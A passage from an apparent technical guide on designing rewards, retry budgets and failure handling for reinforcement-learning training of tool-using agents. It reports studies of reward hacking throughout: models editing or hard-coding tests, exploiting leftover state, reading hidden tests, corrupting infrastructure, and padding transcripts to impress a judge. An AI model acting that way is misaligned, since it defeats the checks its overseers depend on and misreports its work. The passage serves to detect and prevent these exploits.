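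Some designs score a run that ends without an answer lower than a wrong answer. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) gives 0.2 for a wrong answer submitted cleanly and −0.2 for a timeout, a step-limit exit or no answer. This discourages quitting, but it also rewards the agent for submitting an answer it has no reason to believe. In the billing task, a `finish` report of a charge that never happened would get a higher reward than running out of time.

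Penalties on valid episodes can make rule-breaking score better, even when nothing is discarded from training. If an agent can lose points for idling or repeating searches, a valid episode can end up below zero and score worse than a rule-breaking episode that gets exactly zero. *Long-MDR* (2026) prevents this by never letting a valid episode's reward fall below zero, though a heavily penalized valid episode can still tie with a rule-breaking one.

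After an invalid call, training can return the error to the agent or end the episode. In SynPlanResearch-R1, returning the parsing error worked reasonably well for an 8-billion-parameter model. But after about 40 training steps, a 4-billion-parameter model often collapsed into producing large numbers of malformed calls, which crashed the training. The developers then ended any episode at its first malformed call and scored it as a format violation. Under this rule the agent never sees the error, so it gets no practice at repairing calls. The rule therefore makes most sense once malformed calls are becoming more common.

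A builder should check that the agent really wrote an invalid call before penalizing it. *ClawGym II* (2026) describes a parser that read the model's output piece by piece and occasionally cut off a correct tool call. The fix was to parse the whole turn after the model had finished writing it.

Excluding an episode keeps the policy from learning from a wrong grade and can also stabilize training. *SimpleTIR* (2025) drops any episode with a turn that contains neither complete code nor a final answer. Such turns are rare in successful episodes, and the paper links them to improbable text that causes very large updates. Dropping the episode also avoids penalizing good early turns for a later collapse. But the agent controls whether it writes such a turn, so this rule has the same weakness as Cursor's original one.

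Re-running the episode keeps the group at full size, but it uses more compute and gives a second chance to any agent that can trigger a re-run. In the earlier example with good and bad starts, an agent that forced a re-run after every bad start would raise its recorded success rate from 50 to 90 per cent without getting better at the task.

Restarting from a checkpoint repeats less work than starting over, but the checkpoint has to cover everything. *Belayer* (2026), a recovery system for agent training, restores the model's context and the environment to the same point, but does not cover changes to outside systems. If the billing service sits outside the checkpoint, a restored agent will have no record of the charge it made just before the crash. It will charge the customer again, and the ledger will count the duplicate as the agent's error. The builder must also restore the simulated service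 and its ledger.

If only the checker crashed, rerunning it on the saved final state is enough. Cursor takes memory snapshots of its simulated coding environments partly for this purpose.

### Telling the agent's faults from the infrastructure's

The most defensible rule is to exclude an episode only when the infrastructure caused the failure. Epoch AI, a research group, follows a similar rule when reporting results on a software-engineering benchmark. It counts timeouts by the agent as failures and excludes provider errors.

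Pu and colleagues give the fullest published rules for separating an agent's failures from infrastructure failures in training. Their agent writes and runs code in AppWorld, so it can cause almost any fault that the servers can. An episode scores 0 if the agent wrote an infinite loop, used up its own memory allowance or corrupted only its own state. The training program drops the episode if a server process died, if another episode on the same machine exhausted the memory, or if corruption spread between episodes. It drops these episodes before computing the group's mean and standard deviation, so the false failures don't distort the other episodes' advantages.

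*iCoder-27B* (2026) retries only after system errors on a closed list and attributes every other execution failure to the model. If an episode still has no verdict, the training program gives it a marker of −1, outside the normal range of 0 to 1, and leaves it out of the baseline and the update. The marker is there because the model had been learning from infrastructure failures as if they were its own. A closed list is a good default because an unfamiliar fault counts against the model until someone has looked at it.

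Failures are hard to attribute because agents can break infrastructure too. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes an agent that tried to access protected files, corrupted the file system's metadata and forced it to shut down. A server log might record this as a storage fault, and a rule that excuses such faults would then discard an attempt to cheat. Ordinary commands also caused failures, and unlimited command output could use up a lot of storage.

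The rule doesn't have to be perfect. Let $m$ be the share of agent-caused faults that the server wrongly blames on itself. With a baseline shared across tasks and rewards of plus or minus 1, causing a fault beats an honest attempt only if

$$m > \frac{2p}{1+b}$$

With a baseline of 0.4, this is 29 per cent for a task the agent solves 20 per cent of the time, but only 7 per cent for one it solves 5 per cent of the time, so a lenient rule does the most damage on the hardest tasks. Scoring agent-caused faults at −1.2 instead of −1 raises the 7 per cent figure to 19 per cent.

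These considerations suggest the following defaults.

| What happens | Default treatment | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The harness can't parse a call | Return the error and score the episode normally | End the episode as a failure if malformed calls become more common |
| The episode hits a turn, token or time limit | Count as a failure | Successful attempts rarely reach the limit |
| A tool returns an error that the builder injected | Score normally | None, since the fault is part of the task |
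| The sandbox fails before the agent's first action | Re-run | None, since the agent can't have caused it |
| The host or another episode causes a crash | Exclude before computing the baseline | The server's records identify the cause |
| A crash has no clear cause | Count as a failure | Investigate if it recurs |
| The checker crashes | Re-run the checker on the saved state | Count as a failure if only this agent's output crashes it |

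Dropping episodes that a monitor has flagged as hacks needs the same caution, since it too replaces a bad score with none.

Repairing the infrastructure is better than relying on any of these rules. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes an audit in which about 16 per cent of a coding model's early training episodes contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox. The team had first blamed the learning algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. Overfull disks caused timeouts that invalidated 6 to 7 per cent of episodes. A separate bug with environment variables corrupted the checker's verdict on another 6 to 7 per cent of samples. An exclusion rule can't catch that kind of fault because nothing crashes. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2 per cent and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

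*LEGO-RL* (2026) addresses a similar hidden fault in coding environments. If a repository fails to build, the environment stops immediately and reports a setup failure instead of giving the agent a score of zero.

Pu and colleagues also saw a large effect. Before they stabilized their servers, similar runs levelled off at about 47 per cent of AppWorld tasks, and comparable ones later reached 73 to 74 per cent. They can't tell how much of the gain came from excluding faulty episodes, because they didn't log how many they excluded or retrain with those episodes scored as failures. A builder should log every exclusion with its cause, the task's success rate and the training step. If exclusions become more common on hard tasks as training goes on, among episodes of similar length, that suggests the agent has learned to avoid failures by getting episodes excluded.

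## Setting how many attempts the agent gets and what it learns from each

So far, calling `finish` in the billing task has ended the episode. Many environments let the agent submit more than once. The checker scores each submission, and if it fails, the agent is told so and can try again until one passes or it runs out of attempts. This gives the agent practice at correcting mistakes, but it also lets the agent search for a submission that the checker wrongly accepts.

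### How the attempts add up

Suppose a checker accepts a bad submission with probability $e$, independently each time. It rejects $k$ bad submissions in a row with probability $(1-e)^k$, so

$$P(\text{at least one passes}) = 1-(1-e)^k$$

If each try has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing, the chance of at least one wrong pass is 14 per cent with three tries, 40 per cent with ten and 92 per cent with fifty.

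The formula assumes that attempts are independent. A fixed set of unit tests gives an identical file the same result every time, so resubmitting it gains nothing, but a changed file can still pass by luck. When there are few possible answers, an agent can get past even a perfect checker by guessing a different one each time. If the billing task asked which of four invoices is overdue, an agent that never repeated an answer would pass by its fourth submission without opening any of them.

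If the checker is a noisy language model, calling it several times and taking the majority verdict may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which 40 per cent of wrong answers each pass the checker on 5 per cent of calls, and the other 60 per cent each pass on 75 per cent of calls. A single call accepts 47 per cent of wrong answers on average. A majority vote over many calls accepts 60 per cent, because the answers that pass on most calls almost always win the vote.

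*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4 was asked to write wrong patches that would pass the tests for 49 real software bugs. Each passing patch was then run against the correct fix. Of about 120 wrong patches, 18 passed, or 15 per cent. At roughly two and a half patches per bug, the formula predicts a wrong pass on a third of the bugs. The actual share was 22 per cent, because the errors clustered in the weaker test suites. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote the patches, the share of bugs with a wrong pass was 58 per cent. The error rate therefore depends on the policy as well as the checker, and it may rise during training.

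More attempts also change which tasks the passes come from. If a policy solves a task with probability $\alpha$ per attempt, the share of its passes that are wrong is

$$\Psi = \frac{(1-\alpha)e}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)e}$$

as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives. With $e$ at 5 per cent, this is 5 per cent for a task the policy solves half the time, and 83 per cent for one it solves one time in a hundred. If half the tasks are of each kind, 13 per cent of passes are wrong when the agent gets one attempt, and 29 per cent when it gets ten. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) found the same pattern on coding problems. Models solved the easy ones within a few attempts, so later passes came from hard problems and were more often false.

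### What training does with a lucky pass

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two small models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. Random errors slowed learning but barely affected final accuracy. Errors that the model could trigger did much more damage. When the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly", accuracy levelled off early. When it accepted any answer containing "python" instead, accuracy fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write imitation Python output with an invented number.

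The initial error rate did not predict the damage well. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer produced fewer errors at the start than accepting them on both sides, but led to worse results. Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the levelling off, but preventing the collapse required using it on every other step.

These models submitted one answer per episode, so they could not make a random error more likely. An agent with several submissions can do so by submitting again. If it can't solve the task, it passes 5 per cent of the time with one try and 40 per cent of the time with ten. Training would therefore reinforce submitting more wrong answers, even though each error is random.

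*Rate or Fate?* (2026) measures how informative a noisy checker is by $J$, the rate at which it accepts correct work minus the rate at which it accepts incorrect work. If a checker accepts all correct submissions and 5% of incorrect ones, the calculated $J$ for a whole episode falls from 0.95 with one submission to 0.60 with ten and 0.08 with fifty. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that there are no training studies of checkers for agents yet.

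Limiting each episode to one submission doesn't stop the policy from finding checker errors either, because it still attempts each task many times during training. With groups of eight and ten passes through the data, it makes 80 attempts per task. If the checker wrongly passes 5 per cent of attempts, it is 98 per cent likely to do so at least once in those 80. If the error was random, repeating the same behavior won't reproduce it. But if the checker always accepts some trick, an episode that earns the only reward in a group of eight by using it gets an advantage of $\sqrt{7}$, or about 2.6, and the trick becomes more common. An attempt limit can't fix that, so the builder has to repair the checker.

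### What one attempt can reveal to the next

An earlier attempt can help a later one through its verdict, its error text or the state it leaves behind.

| What carries over | Coding example | Billing example | Design that closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | The agent changes a return value until the tests pass | The agent names each invoice in turn as the overdue one | Score once, and withhold the verdict until the episode ends |
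| Error text | "Expected 17, got 12", so the next version returns 17 for that input | "Total should be 36.00" gives away a discount the agent had to work out | Leave expected values out of the messages |
| Leftover state | A saved result makes the next run look faster | A charge from the first attempt satisfies the checker on the second | Restore files, memory and services before each new attempt |

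An agent can search for an exploit faster when each verdict is more detailed. Ten pass-or-fail verdicts carry at most ten bits of information, while ten reports that each give pass-or-fail results for 50 tests can carry 500. A builder who wants to help the agent debug should therefore give details only on tests that don't determine the reward.

*RLEF* (2024), a method for training coding models over several attempts, uses public tests to produce the error messages and private tests to determine the reward. One purpose is to stop the model from copying expected outputs from the error messages into its next answer.

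Some builders deliberately put information from the correct answer into the feedback. *Progress-SQL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write database queries by comparing each attempt with the correct query and returning hints such as "JOIN_MISSING", which name the faulty clause without showing the correct query. Such hints are reasonable for training, but the final score then measures how well the model uses them, so the builder should also test the model without hints.

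Leftover state has caused reward hacking in training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster code for graphics processors, and the model learned to store results under the input's memory address and reuse them in later evaluation runs. The benchmark *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) blocks this by copying the inputs and shifting their memory addresses on every run.

A checker can leave state behind too. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) studies coding agents that handle a series of requests. Its first version ran hidden tests inside the agent's own container and left them there, so the agent could read them while working on later requests. The fix was to take a snapshot of the agent's files and grade a throwaway copy. For the two models with clean runs under both setups, leaving the tests in the container raised scores by 4 to 5 percentage points.

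The agent's memory also carries state from one attempt to the next. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), models played ten games of Wordle in a row with the solution hidden where they could find it. Three of the five models cheated, often only after several games, and a model that cheated once almost always cheated again. Attempts are independent only if the builder clears the transcript as well as the files.

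A reset belongs only between separate attempts at a task. If `create_charge` times out in the middle of an attempt, the agent must learn to deal with not knowing whether the charge exists, and resetting the account would remove that problem.

### What finished models do when no honest submission can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes coding tasks from two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench, and alters the tests to contradict the task description. Some tasks have one wrong expected value, while others have an added test that requires a different output for the same input. The agent has instructions not to modify the tests and to stop if it finds a flawed one. Any pass therefore breaks the instructions, which makes cheating easy to count.

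GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and on 54 per cent of those with contradictory tests, but on only 2.9 per cent of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong value. Some models edited the tests. Others hard-coded the expected answers, wrote objects that count as equal to anything, or counted calls so that the second call returned something different.

Agents could normally submit up to ten times and received feedback on failed tests. Zhong and colleagues varied this setup and other conditions on the SWE-bench tasks.

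| Change | Cheating on impossible tasks | Success on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Several submissions instead of one | Rose from 33% to 38% | Rose from 80% to 83% |
| Hidden tests | Fell almost to zero | Fell |
| Read-only tests | No more edited tests, but hard-coding and similar tricks remained | Recovered from the drop with hidden tests |
| Option to flag the problem and quit | GPT-5 fell from 54% to 9%, o3 from 49% to 12%, Claude Opus 4.1 much less | Fell slightly |

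The figures for several submissions are averages over eight models: four from OpenAI (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini), three Claude models (Sonnet 3.7, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) and Qwen3-Coder. The cheating rates in that row and the flagging row are for contradictory tests.

If each submission had carried an independent 33 per cent chance of cheating, ten submissions would have produced cheating in 98 per cent of episodes. The rate actually rose by five percentage points, which suggests that the model and the task mattered far more than the number of tries. But this comparison probably understates how much feedback matters, because the agents had a shell and the test files in both conditions, and a cap on submissions does little to restrict an agent that can run the checker itself.

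The exact rates are also uncertain. When *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reused the benchmark, it excluded 54 of the 348 SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value and 66 of the 348 with contradictory tests, because the alterations had broken the test files.

Newer tests don't support Zhong and colleagues' suggestion that failed attempts may make models more inclined to cheat. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three newer models the LiveCodeBench tasks with three submissions each. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7 per cent of the tasks, Opus 5.5 on 2.8 per cent and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7 per cent. A longer run of failures didn't make cheating more likely. In 16 of the 55 cases of cheating that Ghosh timed, the model had hard-coded the answer before running any test.

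In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) used their own set of 20 small tasks. GPT-5.6 cheated in 86 per cent of episodes, a Qwen model in 69 per cent and a DeepSeek model in 65 per cent, while two Claude models never did. Pressure, including a repeated-failure condition, had no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. When the researchers added one sentence giving the specification priority over the tests, no model cheated in any of the 280 episodes that included it. They had originally told the models that a task counted as accepted when all tests passed, so some of the cheating may reflect unclear priorities.

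Zhong and colleagues, Ghosh, and Ozer and Nti all tested finished models, but an impossible task would do more harm in a training set than in a test. Every honest episode on the task fails, so any episode that cheats gets a large positive advantage. Builders can create such tasks by accident. When Rajan had a model write extra tests to block wrong patches, 61.9 per cent of those tests also rejected the correct patch. A known correct solution should therefore pass each new test before the test is used in training.

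Training needs to reward the agent for flagging a problem. If flagging scores 0, it does no better than failing, and cheating still scores 1. A builder could include some tasks known to be impossible and give 1 for flagging those, but 0 for flagging a solvable task. Partial credit for every flag would teach the agent to quit when a task is merely hard.

### Choosing a budget and a price

Allowing only one submission per episode best protects against random checker errors, but it gives the agent no practice at responding to failure. In *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-turn LLM Reasoning*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained on single attempts at mathematics gave the same wrong answer five times running in 70 per cent of the cases it failed. Allowing several attempts during training, with only a message such as "try again" after each wrong answer, improved accuracy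 over several attempts by up to 14 per cent. They also penalized repeated answers, which on multiple-choice questions could simply teach the agent to try each option in turn.

Once the number of attempts is set, the builder must decide whether a late success should earn as much reward as an early one. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the model a random number of attempts, from one to five, on each question and rewards late successes as much as early ones so that the model can explore freely in its early attempts. But this does little to encourage a correct first answer, except on the one in five questions where the model has only one attempt.

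Pass@K training also rewards success at any attempt, but its $K$ attempts are independent samples with no feedback between them. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) defines the reward as 1 if any sample is correct. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this training keeps the model's answers varied and leads it to solve more problems. Pass@K training needs a reliable checker, because if the checker accepts 5 per cent of wrong answers, ten wrong samples earn the reward about 40 per cent of the time.

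A penalty for each extra submission can discourage guessing without discouraging honest corrections. If success earns a reward of 1 and each extra submission subtracts $c$, another try is worthwhile only when its chance of passing exceeds $c$. Suppose a blind guess passes 5 per cent of the time and an honest correction 30 per cent. A penalty of 0.1 then makes correction worthwhile but not guessing. But in a group where every episode fails, rewards differ only by the penalty, so GRPO reinforces the episodes in which the agent gave up soonest. Exempting the first few extra submissions from the penalty would reduce this problem.

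Liu et al. and Zhang et al. instead multiply the reward for success by a factor below 1 for each further attempt. Zhang et al. explain that this decay is meant to get the model to a correct query in fewer attempts. But it never makes a last guess unprofitable, because even after several failures another guess can still earn a little reward, while stopping earns none.

*Progress-SQL* also rewards the improvement from the first query to the last, which creates a separate incentive to start badly. If the model never gets a question right, it receives no decayed reward for success, so a worse first query raises the total reward by making the improvement larger. Measuring progress from a fixed starting point, such as an empty query, would remove this incentive.

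An agent that gets feedback from public tests but is scored on hidden ones can correct its work as many times as the budget allows without learning the hidden results. *MURPHY* (2025) evaluates coding models this way. By contrast, in *Beyond Binary* (2026), the same tests provide the feedback and end the episode when they pass, so a solution that fits only those tests is treated as finished.

Splitting tests into visible and hidden sets doesn't stop an agent from fitting its work to the visible ones. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, with visible tests for individual features and hidden tests that combined them. Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones, depending on the search strategy. More rounds of revision didn't reliably close the gap,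 and in several settings the worst cases got worse. One agent produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorized test inputs.

Much of that gap may be ordinary incomplete work. *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. The hidden score is useful for training either way, because it withholds the reward from both incomplete work and reward hacking. The hidden tests still need to be good, since training optimizes against them across episodes even if the agent never sees their results.

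In the billing task, the agent can get public feedback from `list_charges` as often as it likes. The builder can therefore allow a single `finish` call, wait for pending requests to complete, and score the effect ledger once without telling the agent the result.

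## Discouraging needless repeats while keeping useful retries

The billing agent can call `list_charges` without limit, so it may start making needless calls. Penalizing repeated calls can discourage this, but agents also repeat calls to recover from errors. The trained chemistry agent described earlier read an error message, corrected the name of an argument and reissued the call. A precision term that counts every call, like the one Dariani and colleagues used, slightly reduces the reward for recovering this way.

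In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) show a longer recovery by an agent they trained to plan trips. For a journey from St. Petersburg to Appleton, Wisconsin, the agent looked up the driving distance and got no result. It tried Milwaukee and Green Bay, also without a result, then searched for flights, found one each way and finished within the $1,200 budget. Giving up early can do as much harm as repeating calls. In another episode, an agent found that no room in its chosen city met the traveler's requirements, and it put an unsuitable room in the plan when it could have tried another city.

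As a rule of thumb, a retry is useful if something relevant has changed since the last attempt, or if the failure was temporary and the call is safe to repeat. The agent may have changed the call itself, for example by correcting an argument, or changed its environment, for example by editing the code before rerunning tests. Retrying a search that hit a rate limit is useful because the limit soon lifts and searching twice does no harm. A `create_charge` call that timed out is safe to retry only with its original idempotency key. Rerunning the same tests on unchanged code is not useful unless their results vary between runs.

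Calling `list_charges` again after a minute is harder to classify. The agent has changed nothing, but the original request may have committed late and changed the account. The second call is therefore useful while the tool contract allows that request to be pending.

### Repeating a command to impress a judge

An agent can gain from needless repeats if a judge mistakes them for effort. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, ran into this problem while training agents for coding and terminal work. Their agent first writes a plan for the task. A language model then divides the episode into the plan's stages, such as reproducing a bug or testing a fix. Each stage has conditions that the agent should meet by the end of that stage. Programs check some conditions, and a language-model judge checks the rest.

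Stage checks can show progress before the agent ever succeeds. On one hard terminal task, the agent failed at the first three points where Wang and colleagues tested it, while the share of stages that passed rose from 2 in 8 to 5 in 6. But one possible condition for passing a stage is that the agent repeatedly tried to fix and retest its code, and Wang and colleagues warn that an agent can mislead the judge by simply running the same test command several times.

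Their remedy is a set of programmed rules that flag suspicious steps. Let $\alpha$ be 1 if the episode succeeds and −1 if it fails, and let $\beta$ be 1 if the step's stage passes its checks and −1 if it doesn't. A clean step earns

$$r_0 = \alpha + w\beta, \qquad w = 0.5 \text{ if } \alpha = 1, \quad w = 0.2 \text{ if } \alpha = -1$$

and a flagged step earns $\min(-1, r_0)$.

| Episode | Stage | Clean step | Flagged step |
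|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Verified | 1.5 | −1 |
| Succeeds | Not verified | 0.5 | −1 |
| Fails | Verified | −0.8 | −1 |
| Fails | Not verified | −1.2 | −1.2 |

Taking the minimum can lower a step's reward but never raise it. A clean step earns no bonus, so the agent can't collect reward by adding harmless steps, as it could if every successful call earned one. The update also averages over the steps in a stage, so twenty steps at 1.5 carry no more weight than two such steps.

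The penalty affects clean steps indirectly, because each step's advantage depends on the other rewards in its group. If nine clean steps in a stage earn 1.5 and one flagged step earns −1, the flagged step gets an advantage of −3 and each clean step gets +0.33. Without the penalty, all ten would have earned 1.5 and had an advantage of zero, so the policy would have learned nothing from them.

These process rewards apply only if no episode in the group succeeds or at least 75 per cent do, which is 24 or more in the groups of 32 used in the main training runs. In all other groups, every step earns $\alpha$, so repeats aren't penalized. The judge's verdict doesn't count in those groups either, so impressing it earns nothing, but training still reinforces any repeats in the successful episodes. Wang and colleagues chose to use process rewards at the two extremes because outcome rewards alone give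 less stable updates there.

The formulas can favor flagged repeats in groups where every episode fails. A flagged step in a verified stage earns −1, which is higher than the −1.2 for an unflagged step in an unverified stage. If most of the group's episodes leave the stage unverified, the average reward is close to −1.2, so a flagged repeat that persuades the judge to verify the stage gets a positive advantage. Lowering the −1 in the formula to −1.5 would fix this, because every flagged step would then score below every unflagged one.

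### What happened without the penalty

Wang and colleagues anticipated the hack and also measured it. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on coding tasks for 30 training steps, once with the penalty for flagged steps and once without it. Without the penalty, repeated commands rose 66.8 per cent above the untrained model's level, and the agent made 18.7 per cent more tool calls than the penalized version. It filled its context with `echo` commands and repeated reads. The unpenalized agent solved 49.4 per cent of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, while the penalized version solved 56.0 per cent and showed almost no flagged repeats.

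Almost no repeats were flagged, which is unsurprising because training penalized the same behavior that the count measures. The difference in accuracy is stronger evidence that the penalty helped, although it seems to rest on one training run per version. The penalty also covers other behavior, such as steps with no tool call, so discouraging repeats may account for only part of the difference.

The agent plausibly repeated commands because doing so earned higher scores from the judge, but the experiment doesn't establish that. Wang and colleagues also trained a version on outcome rewards alone, without a judge. Counting the repeated commands in that run would have tested the explanation, but they don't report a count.

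### Which repeats the rules catch

Two of the six rules deal directly with repeats. One flags the third consecutive run of the same shell command. The other flags any rerun of a command within a stage if the agent has done nothing to change the environment. The table compares them with the working test.

| What the agent reruns | Useful? | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, after editing the code | Yes | No |
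| Tests, with no edit | No | Yes |
| Tests, with no edit but a harmless option added | No | Probably not |
| A page request that failed with a network error | Yes | Yes |
| A look at the log of a build that is still running | Yes | Yes |

The rules suit most coding tasks, where little changes unless the agent changes it. In the billing task, they would penalize an agent for waiting to see whether a charge commits late. They would flag the agent's second check of the charge list as a rerun, and a separate rule against commands that only wait would flag the pause.

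A builder who borrows these rules should exempt reruns after a temporary error and reruns while an earlier request may still be running. The harness can detect both cases from the earlier result and the tool contract. Uber's environment for support agents already does part of this by penalizing a repeat only if an earlier identical call succeeded. The rules take little compute because they only parse commands, but the rest of the method takes much more because it needs large language models to formalize every plan and divide every episode into stages.

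### Judging whether each call was necessary

A language model can also judge whether the agent needed each tool call. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, did this to stop agents from picking tools because of irrelevant cues. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running Python. In some runs they added a meaningless tag, such as an imitation web-index label, to every factual question. The agent learned to search when it saw the tag. On grade-school mathematics problems, it searched 40.1 per cent of the time with the tag and 0.9 per cent without it.

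In further runs, a small model, GPT-5 Nano, judged whether each call was necessary. Each unnecessary call reduced the agent's reward by 0.5, while a correct answer added 1. Searches on the tagged problems fell to 0.2 per cent, and accuracy on them was 92.8 per cent, compared with 83.0 per cent without the penalty. On harder problems with the same tag, searches fell from 22.6 per cent to zero. Accuracy there was 55.2 per cent, slightly higher than without the penalty but below the 59.0 per cent of an agent that had never trained with tags.

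The penalty suppressed the pointless searches, though each result comes from a single run of 30 training steps. Yang and colleagues report the penalized agent's results only for mathematics, where searching is unnecessary, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

This judge would also be bad at telling needless repeats from useful retries. It receives the question, the tool and the tool's input, but none of the earlier calls, so it would approve a needed search as readily the fifth time as the first. Its instructions classify double-checking as unnecessary. In the billing task, it would probably approve a second `create_charge` call, since the task requires a charge, and penalize the `list_charges` call that would have prevented the duplicate. If the look-up reduced the reward by 0.5, checking first would earn more than a blind retry only if the charge had gone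 through in more than half of all timeouts.

A fixed penalty per call can also discourage an agent from trying a task. Three unnecessary calls reduce the reward for a correct answer to −0.5, which is worse than the 0 for a wrong answer without any calls. The judge will also wrongly flag some needed calls. If it flags one in ten, the agent loses an average of 0.5 in penalties on a task that needs ten calls. An agent that solves such a task less than half the time would then get more reward by answering immediately without tools.

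### How call scores can teach agents to avoid tools

Agents can learn to avoid tools even when no call gets a negative score. In *Empowering LLM Tool Invocation with Tool-call Reward Model*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to score each call from 0 to 1 for being both necessary and well made. They added these scores to the reward for agents that answer questions by searching. When they pooled all the call scores in a GRPO group and subtracted the mean, the agents began to make fewer calls.

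This happens because later calls build on earlier mistakes and so tend to score lower. Suppose every episode in a group makes three calls that score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The pooled mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each third call gets an advantage of −1.22. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping after two calls. To fix this, Ma and colleagues compared each call only with others in the same position, which would make every advantage in this example zero.

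A retry always comes after another call, so pooling probably discourages retries more than most calls, though Ma and colleagues didn't measure this. Comparing steps within the same stage, as Wang and colleagues do, should reduce the problem too.

With pooled scores, the agent made 2.36 calls per question and answered 41.2 per cent correctly, compared with 2.72 calls and 42.5 per cent with separate comparisons for each position. The effect on accuracy was small, and some of the calls that pooling removed may have been unnecessary. Pooling removed about half a call per question on simple factual questions, but only 0.2 to 0.3 on questions that require several linked look-ups.

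What the scores measured made a larger difference. Ma and colleagues tested this with PPO, another training algorithm, which gave lower accuracy overall.

| What the call score rewards | Calls per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Well-made calls | 3.96 | 31.1% |
| Necessary calls | 2.82 | 32.3% |
| Calls that are both | 2.75 | 34.9% |

The agent could search up to five times. When the reward scored only how well it made each call, it made nearly four searches on every set of questions, presumably because a well-worded search can score highly regardless of how many came before it. A score for whether each call was necessary can prevent this if the judge sees the earlier calls. The model that labeled Ma and colleagues' training data saw whole episodes. In one, the agent used nearly the same words in two searches about whether the United States and Puerto Rico are the same country, and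 the labeler marked this as unnecessary duplication. In a sample of 100 episodes, human reviewers judged 89 per cent of the necessity labels correct.

Even good scores for individual calls need a small weight in the reward. Under PPO, the best results came with a weight of 0.05 per call. Raising it to 0.3 reduced accuracy to 30.6 per cent, below the 32.8 per cent of an agent trained without call scores. With a weight of 0.3, five highly rated calls can earn 1.5, more than a correct answer earns.

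### Practicing on injected failures

An agent also needs to practice on failures to learn good retries. To test how many failures training can tolerate, Wu and colleagues made tool calls fail at random while a 3-billion-parameter model learned to plan trips. Each failure returned the same message, that the tool was not available. Test performance stayed roughly stable at failure rates up to 5 per cent. At 10 per cent, training was slower and less steady, and the agent did noticeably worse on the test.

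These percentages apply to each call, so their effect depends on how many calls a task needs. The example episodes used to prepare the model averaged about nine calls. At that length, a 5 per cent failure rate affects 37 per cent of episodes and a 10 per cent rate affects 61 per cent. A 5 per cent rate affects only 14 per cent of billing episodes with three calls. It makes more sense to choose the share of episodes that should contain a failure and calculate the rate per call from that.

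The decline at a 10 per cent failure rate suggests that the agent didn't reliably learn to retry. An agent that retried each failed call once would have obtained all nine results in 91 per cent of episodes, and retrying was safe because every tool only looked up information. The error message may have contributed, since "not available" suggests an outage, whereas an immediate retry would have worked nine times in ten.

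Wu and colleagues tested every agent with failures switched off, so their results show how much failures during training disrupted learning, not whether the agents learned to recover from them. Testing with failures switched on, and counting how often the agent retries, switches tools or gives up, would help show that.

Varying the wording of injected errors is also sensible, because an agent that always sees the same sentence before a harmless retry might learn to retry whenever that sentence appears, including after a failed write. Yang and colleagues' agent similarly learned to respond to a meaningless tag when at least 80 per cent of the tagged training questions were paired with search, but not when 70 per cent were. Nobody seems to have tested whether error messages have the same effect.

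### Error messages that say what to change

A more informative error message can turn a needless repeat into a useful retry. In *Don’t Just Fine-tune the Agent, Tune the Environment*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) rewrote the errors that simulated tools returned during training. With the original messages, the agent could do little but guess or repeat the call. A flight-booking tool that had reported "No available route" now reported invalid airport codes, which hinted that the agent should look up the codes first. A file tool that had reported a missing file now returned an error saying that it accepted names but not paths.

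In training runs with a 7-billion-parameter model, the new messages improved performance by more than 20 per cent on two difficult kinds of task, those where the user had left out a necessary detail and those where a necessary tool was missing. The messages probably also reduced needless repeats, but Lu and colleagues don't report how often agents retried.

An agent could come to depend on these hints, so the last stage of training restored the original messages. The model's average score rose from 32.0 to 36.9 per cent during that stage. Removing the hints therefore did no visible harm, though the extra training may explain the rise.

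Informative errors take work, because someone has to find out why calls to each tool fail and write the messages. They can also encourage the agent to send a call just to learn from the error. That is harmless for a search but risky for a payment, so a tool that changes anything should check its arguments before it acts. Like the airport message, the error should identify the faulty argument but leave out the correct value. For `create_charge`, the message could be "Nothing was charged: the amount must be in cents", so the agent knows what to correct and that it can safely call again.

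## Testing for retry exploits before and during training

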